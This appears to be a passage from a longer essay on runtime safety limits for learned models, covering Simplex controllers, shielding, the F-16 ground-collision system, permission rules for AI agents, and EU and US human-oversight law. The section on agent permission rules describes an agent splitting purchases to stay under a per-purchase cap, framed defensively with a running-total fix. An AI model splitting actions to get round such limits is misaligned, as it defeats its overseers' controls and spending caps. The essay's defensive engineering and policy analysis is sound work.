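A written rule can stop a learned model from taking an action that leads to a known danger, and leave all other decisions to the model. Engineers use this design mostly for cars, aircraft and robots, where a learned model may outperform any simple rule but nobody can prove that it will always act safely.

### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

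George Pappas, who chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' 2025 report, said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

The two figures measure slightly different things. Accuracy usually reflects errors per prediction, while aviation counts dangerous failures per flight hour, but the gap is enormous by either measure. A camera system that classifies ten images a second with 97% accuracy makes 1,080 errors an hour. Most do no harm because the next image corrects them, but a few might not be corrected in time.

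Testing alone can't close this gap. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once per billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying non-stop would take more than 340 years to accumulate that many hours.

The National Academies report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. One reason is that training tends to reduce the overall error rate by improving performance on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Models also pick up accidental patterns. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

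A separate safeguard changes what engineers have to prove. If a network makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, and the safeguard misses one in a million of those errors, an accident happens once in a billion hours. The safeguard still has to be extremely reliable, but it can be much simpler than the network. The calculation assumes that the two fail independently, but fog that obscures a car's only camera could make both fail.

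### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of this design is called the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, which can be a learned model; a simpler backup controller, which engineers design to guarantee safety; and a decision module that switches between them. They repeat the following steps many times a second:

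1. The learned model proposes an action.
2. The monitor, which is part of the decision module, predicts where the machine would be and how fast it would be moving after that action.
3. It checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine out of danger from there.
4. If so, the machine carries out the model's action. If not, the backup takes over.

The third step matters because a violation can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine inside a safe set, which contains only the situations from which the backup can avoid a violation indefinitely.

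Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every step. The first approach needs less computing in operation but becomes impractical for complex machines. The second depends on predicting the manoeuvre accurately, which is harder for longer manoeuvres.

### When the car has to brake

Suppose a learned model drives a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup controller can only brake as hard as possible. If the car's speed is v, the delay before the brakes bite is t and the braking deceleration is a, the car needs a distance of

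vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. It covers the first part during the delay and the second while braking. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², that is 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the model keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s².

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Current distance to obstacle | 54.0 m | 52.0 m |
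| Current speed | 20.0 m/s | 20.2 m/s |
| Distance after the proposed action | 52.0 m | 50.0 m |
| Stopping distance after the proposed action | 50.9 m | 51.8 m |
| Result | Model's action goes ahead | Backup brakes |

At the second check, the car can still stop in time, but it couldn't if it accelerated for another tenth of a second. The backup therefore brakes immediately, and the car stops about a metre from the obstacle.

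A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 70 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A design that relies on a human driver as the backup therefore has to raise the alarm about 20 metres earlier, and will raise it in many situations where an automatic system could have waited.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve half the expected deceleration, the car in the table hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The designer could assume a wet road at all times, but the car would then need 90 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the backup would often interrupt safe driving on dry days.

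*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a mobile robot. The researchers calculate the safe region for the current conditions and let the system choose among several backup controllers, which gives the learned controller more freedom. The robot stayed safe in tests even when they deliberately introduced faults.

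The designer also has to decide when to return control to the model. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the traditional design never does. The paper proposes returning control once it is safe and retraining the model to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. If control returns too readily, the car can alternate rapidly between accelerating and braking. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out parts. One remedy is a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away.

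The main advantage of Simplex is that developers can retrain the model without verifying the safeguard again, because the safeguard doesn't depend on how the model works. Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the model is safe on its own. They also advise against using Simplex where a simple controller could do the whole job, since a monitor and a backup add cost and more parts that can fail.

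### Removing unsafe options first

Simplex checks the action that the model has chosen. Shielding can work the other way round, by removing unsafe actions before the model chooses. (Some researchers use the word for both.)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s, 53 metres from the obstacle, and can accelerate, hold its speed or brake. After a tenth of a second of acceleration, it would need 51.8 metres to stop but have only 51.0, so the shield removes that option. If it held its speed, it would need 50.9 metres, so the shield keeps that option, with a few centimetres to spare. The model can then choose between holding its speed and braking. Under Simplex, a proposal to accelerate would have triggered full braking, even though holding speed was still safe.

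A shield is easy to apply to a short list of options. For steering angles or engine power, which vary continuously, a filter can instead calculate the safe action closest to the one the model proposed. This makes interventions smoother, but it takes more computation.

Shields are also useful during training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and developers often try to make it safe by penalizing dangerous actions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the right penalty is hard to set and doesn't guarantee safety once the model is in use. A shield lets a robot learn without crashing, though researchers are still working out how best to include one in training.

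Researchers can use this kind of filter on programs they have never seen. The Robotarium is a laboratory where anyone can submit code over the internet to control a group of small robots. Checking every program in advance would be impractical, so a filter adjusts the robots' movements when they are about to collide.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force has used fixed limits of this kind on F-16 fighter jets since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

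Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins the instant that path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes have caused about 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Both organisations helped develop the system, and a count of saves can't show how often it failed or intervened needlessly. But the 2016 save is hard to attribute to anything else, because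 the pilot was unconscious as the jet dived.

This arrangement reverses human review, because the software overrules the person. The F-16 record shows that explicit limits can work on a fast machine with a human pilot, but it doesn't test them on a learned model. The software treats the pilot like any other controller, so the same structure would work with a neural network, but a network might get into dangerous situations more often, or into different ones.

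### Keeping false alarms rare

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing crashes third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

The designers therefore had to define "unnecessary". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, researchers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground. They did not count activations after that limit as nuisances, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 2016 dive, the jet was losing more than 900 feet a second, so it fell more than 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

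Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. The system also doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is flying too slowly, or if a supporting part has failed. These exceptions prevent dangerous interventions, but each also reduces the protection the system provides.

The US Navy and Marine Corps have tested a version for older F/A-18 jets that warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports that testers devoted 16 of the 64 test flights to checking for false warnings and unnecessary recoveries. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy will also install Auto GCAS on newer jets.

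A machine with several limits needs a way to choose between them. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at the same time. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it might enter the forbidden airspace to avoid the ground. Engineers can instead design all the limits together, which can produce better manoeuvres but costs more and takes longer.

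### What aviation regulators accept

Regulators have not yet decided how to approve learned models for safety-critical work in aircraft. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers have to trace each function of conventional aviation software to a written requirement and test it. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so there is often no written requirement to trace that behaviour to.

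The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed plans of the regulators discussed here. EASA (2026) states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that placing a person in the loop isn't enough. It sorts AI into levels, from systems that only process information (level 0) to those that operate with little or no real-time human intervention (level 3).

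In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also published draft guidance that it says covers reinforcement learning and level 3 systems for the first time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is also developing guidance. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the two agencies have agreed to align their approval procedures for advanced technologies, including automated flight decks.

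Fixed limits may make approval quicker, because engineers can verify the monitor and backup by familiar methods. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for using such limits in unmanned aircraft, but that isn't general permission to put a learned model in control of an airliner.

### Permission rules for AI agents

The same idea applies to AI agents that buy things, change files or run commands. Before an agent's request takes effect, ordinary software compares it with a list of rules and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. A company might let an agent read any customer record, forbid it to delete one, and cap each purchase at $500. The software applies these rules the same way to every request, unlike users who have fallen into the habit of approving almost everything.

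The purchase cap has the same weakness as a monitor that checks only whether the car has hit the wall. An agent could make ten purchases of $450, each within the limit, and spend $4,500. The software has to keep a running total and check whether the next purchase would push it over a limit. With a daily cap of $2,000, it would allow four of the ten purchases and block the fifth.

An organisation also has to measure how much useful work the rules prevent. It could replay a log of past requests through the rules and have people judge which of the blocked ones were harmful. Suppose 10,000 requests include 20 harmful ones, and the rules block 15 of those along with 300 legitimate ones. The rules then prevent 75% of the harmful actions and block about 3% of the legitimate ones. If a typical task takes 20 requests and the blocks fall at random, about 46% of legitimate tasks will hit at least one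 block. The blocks would probably cluster in a few kinds of task, so the organisation should count interrupted tasks as well as blocked requests.

Counting harmful requests isn't enough either, because one of the five that got through might do more damage than the other 19 combined.

Stopping the agent is usually the simplest fallback, but it isn't always safe. If a rule stops an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, both databases may be unusable. The designer could require the agent to keep the old database intact until the move has succeeded, so that there is always a working copy.

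### Hazards that a rule can't describe or detect

Fixed limits work only for hazards that designers can specify and the system can sense. Designers can specify a collision as the distance between two objects reaching zero, but whether the system can sense one coming depends on its sensors. Boeing's MCAS, for example, applied its rule correctly to readings from a faulty sensor.

The National Academies report warns that object detection itself often uses machine learning. If a network fails to recognise a pedestrian and the monitor relies on the same network, the monitor will calculate a safe stopping distance to the wrong object. A separate radar could help, as long as it doesn't fail in the same conditions.

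Limits on where a system operates can have the same problem. A car might be allowed to drive itself only on motorways in good weather, but if a learned model classifies the weather, its errors can let the car drive itself in bad weather. The report also says that software for detecting unfamiliar objects is never perfect, and that designers can't fully check it before the system is in use.

One response is to make the limits stricter when the system can detect less. If fog prevents the car in the earlier example from detecting obstacles more than 20 metres away, it must be able to stop within 20 metres. The formula then gives a maximum speed of about 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. This protects the car even if it can't identify the obstacle, but the car still needs a correct estimate of how far away it can detect one.

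A wrong diagnosis usually fails the first condition. A monitor could detect that "pneumonia" was the wrong answer for a particular patient only by diagnosing the patient itself, so it would need the same kind of verification as the model it checks.

A hospital can still limit some consequences of a wrong diagnosis. The repeat-scan rule for nodules of 6 mm or more does this, because it depends on the nodule's size, not on whether the network is right. A hospital can also block any dose above a fixed maximum, but that limit would allow a normal dose of a drug for a disease the patient doesn't have.

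Medicine also often lacks a safe backup. A car can stop, and an aircraft can circle at a safe height, but if a monitor blocks a treatment, the patient may get worse without it. The closest equivalent is often to order another test or call a doctor, and the outcome then depends on whether either one finds the error in time.

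## What the law asks of reviewers and who answers for a missed error

The law requires a person to take part in many critical decisions, so an organisation can't always choose freely among these designs. The laws covered here differ in what they require of that person, and none sets a minimum catch rate.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and on deployers, which use it. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many in medicine, hiring, credit scoring and public administration. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, updated to July 2026, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

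- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that deployers must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities. If each checker catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 16%. But if each also wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, the pair rejects almost 10% of them.

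The AI Act's high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

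The duty concerning automation bias is also limited, because it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how long a radiologist has for each scan. Even doctors who had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

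*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the software has an override button and that staff have attended a course, but measuring how many errors staff catch would take an experiment.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

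Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has since replaced Article 22 with new provisions, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

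The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

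The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also pointed out that OQ would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't made the decision, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

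The court didn't specify how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. The case also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it's less clear how far the reasoning extends to an agency whose own staff review its own AI. Hamburg's data protection regulator saw wider implications on the day of the ruling. In its view, reported in DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, organisations often use AI systems, like credit scores, to prepare decisions.

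### A US rule, and what the three require

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. One of them, a 2020 Washington State law, lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". Green lists it among the rules that require reviewers to have the competence and authority to override the system. Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are also building frameworks for government AI that include human review requirements, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

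| Rule | Person takes part | Competence | Authority to override | Measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or afterwards on request where an exception applies | In official guidance | In official guidance | No |
| Washington State | Yes, for high-impact decisions | Yes | Yes | No |

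A reviewer could meet every requirement in this table and still miss most of the AI's errors.

### Green's argument

Green concluded that none of the 41 documents was based on good evidence that people can do the job assigned to them. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 emphasised the official's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" involvement without setting a standard for it. Green argues that such rules fail to help and also do harm, because they make it acceptable to use a system that nobody would trust on its own.

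One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but it allowed judges to consult it when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in this case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it can change sentences, and if it can, all the court's doubts apply.

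Similarly, Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm before it starts, by publishing a report that answers two questions.

1. **Should an algorithm have any part in this decision?** Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, Green would ban outright. Otherwise the answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision requires judgment about individual circumstances. A trustworthy algorithm could make most of the decisions that follow fixed criteria. An untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion.
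2. **Does human oversight of it work?** The agency would run experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. It could go ahead only if they made better decisions with the algorithm and could do the checking expected of them. It would also have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

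I find the demand for evidence persuasive, but Green's summary of the research is too sweeping. Green treats the Allegheny County call workers, who caught many faulty scores, only as an exception. Later experiments show that reviewers' performance varies enormously with the task, which is a good reason to test each system separately. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the algorithm, although officials may be making worse decisions without it. An agency that must wait two years for approval should at least measure how many errors its staff make in the meantime.

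### Reasons for review that accuracy doesn't measure

Supporters of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. The GDPR's recitals, which explain the law's aims, mention the right to obtain an explanation and to challenge a decision. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that Article 86 of the AI Act also provides for an explanation. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 to human dignity because the article protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

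Green acknowledges several of these reasons. Fixed criteria can't anticipate everyone's circumstances, and Green cites the philosophical argument that justice for individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics or context. A named official can also take responsibility in a way that software can't. Someone who holds these views might want a person to decide even if the AI made fewer mistakes, so measuring how many AI errors reviewers catch couldn't disprove them.

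But these reasons support particular kinds of review. An explanation is of little use if the reviewer doesn't know why the system reached its result, as the bank didn't in the SCHUFA case. An appeal requires somebody who will listen to new facts and can change the outcome. An official who approves a recommendation in 30 seconds, without contacting the person affected, provides neither a useful explanation nor an appeal.

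### One benefit denial

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. The agency's AI finds a €3,000 deposit in her bank records, treats it as income and recommends denying the application. The money was a loan from her brother to pay overdue rent, but nothing in the file shows this. A caseworker reads the same file, agrees with the recommendation and sends the refusal.

This review satisfies a rule that only requires a person to take part. Even a caseworker with the training and authority that the AI Act will require might miss the error, because the fact that would expose it isn't on the screen.

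Green's test would probably have revealed the problem before launch. Suppose the agency gives its caseworkers 1,000 old files in which the AI recommends a denial, and it knows from later investigations that 100 of these recommendations are wrong. If the caseworkers catch 40, the agency learns that 60 eligible people in every 1,000 recommended denials would lose their benefit despite the review. It could then require caseworkers to phone the applicant about any unexplained deposit.

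The other reasons for review also support the phone call, since it lets her explain herself before the agency decides. In this case, hearing her improves accuracy because she has information that neither the AI nor the caseworker has.

An appeal could correct the error later, but only if she files one. Suppose 12 of the 60 people appeal and nine win. The other 51 still go without money they are entitled to, and some may already have lost their homes. Green similarly objects that Article 22's right to human intervention leaves people to seek help after the harm is done, when many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

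The two arguments diverge if the AI is so accurate that caseworkers would wrongly override more recommendations than they would rightly correct. On accuracy alone, the agency should then stop asking caseworkers to check every file. It could still give every applicant a clear explanation and quick access to an official who can reverse the decision, though this wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never be the first to refuse a person help.

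### When the nearest person takes the blame

If the wrongful refusal becomes a scandal, the agency can point out that a caseworker signed it. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

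Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After an automatic shutdown, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged and set off the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

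Green describes a more recent case, in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The city's police chief and the companies that made the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it anyway.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. This case fits the idea less well because the operator could probably have prevented the crash by paying attention, although Uber's poor supervision also contributed.

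An organisation can investigate whether a reviewer was to blame for missing an error by giving the same case to other trained reviewers, with the same information and time. If 18 out of 20 catch the error, the reviewer who missed it may have been careless. If only three do, the organisation had assigned a job that most people would fail. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place their duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual reviewer.

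### Does liability make reviewers follow the AI or override it?

The fear of blame can push a reviewer either way, depending on which mistake is more likely to get them into trouble. Let p be the caseworker's estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. Let F be the expected cost to the caseworker of following a wrong recommendation, and V the expected cost of overriding a correct one. Overriding is the safer choice for the caseworker only if pF is greater than (1 − p)V, which means

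p > V/(V + F)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the caseworker should override the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. But in the example, a wrongful refusal is discovered only when an appeal succeeds, which happens for nine people in 60, or 15%. Suppose auditors find 60% of wrongful payments, and the agency punishes both mistakes equally when it finds them. Overriding a refusal then lowers the caseworker's risk of punishment only if the chance that the AI is wrong is above 0.6/(0.6 + 0.15), or 80%. A caseworker who is 75% sure that the AI is wrong would still be safer following it.

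The bail studies by Albright and by Angelova and colleagues suggest that officials respond to incentives like these, whether from possible blame or an approaching election. Spatola argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can also make it rational for officials to defer to an AI.

These studies concern public criticism and pressure at work. None measured the effect of being sued or prosecuted, so the effect of legal liability remains uncertain. Holding people accountable also doesn't necessarily make them better at finding errors, as the cockpit experiment showed.

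Rules against rubber-stamping can create the opposite pressure, to reject recommendations. Green reports that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. A reviewer who worries about this could reject a few recommendations just to look independent, and if the AI is nearly always right, most of those rejections would be mistakes. An agency could reduce both pressures by judging reviewers on a sample of cases with known answers instead of on how often they agree with the AI.

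### Whether the same laws cover written rules

A rule-based system that replaces a learned model may fall outside the AI Act. Recital 12 excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but includes those that draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded.

That line is hard to find in practice. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but a later paragraph mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The guidelines exclude predictions as simple as an average and software that follows fixed instructions. They also mention logistic regression when excluding tools that speed up mathematical optimisation, but that doesn't settle whether a fitted formula that estimates a patient's risk of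 cancer counts as AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised the draft for having no obvious logic behind its examples. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Court of Justice will ultimately decide what counts as AI.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind, whether it uses AI or fixed rules, so the judges in the SCHUFA case didn't need to ask whether the score came from AI.

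If an EU country ran a scheme like Robodebt, the income averaging would probably fall outside the AI Act, so the agency wouldn't need to give anyone the training or authority that Articles 14 and 26 require. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply if the system issued debts without a person's involvement, but a national law could authorise this if it included safeguards such as the right to human intervention. An official who intervened would need to be able to question the use of averaging, because checking only the arithmetic would leave the false debt in place.
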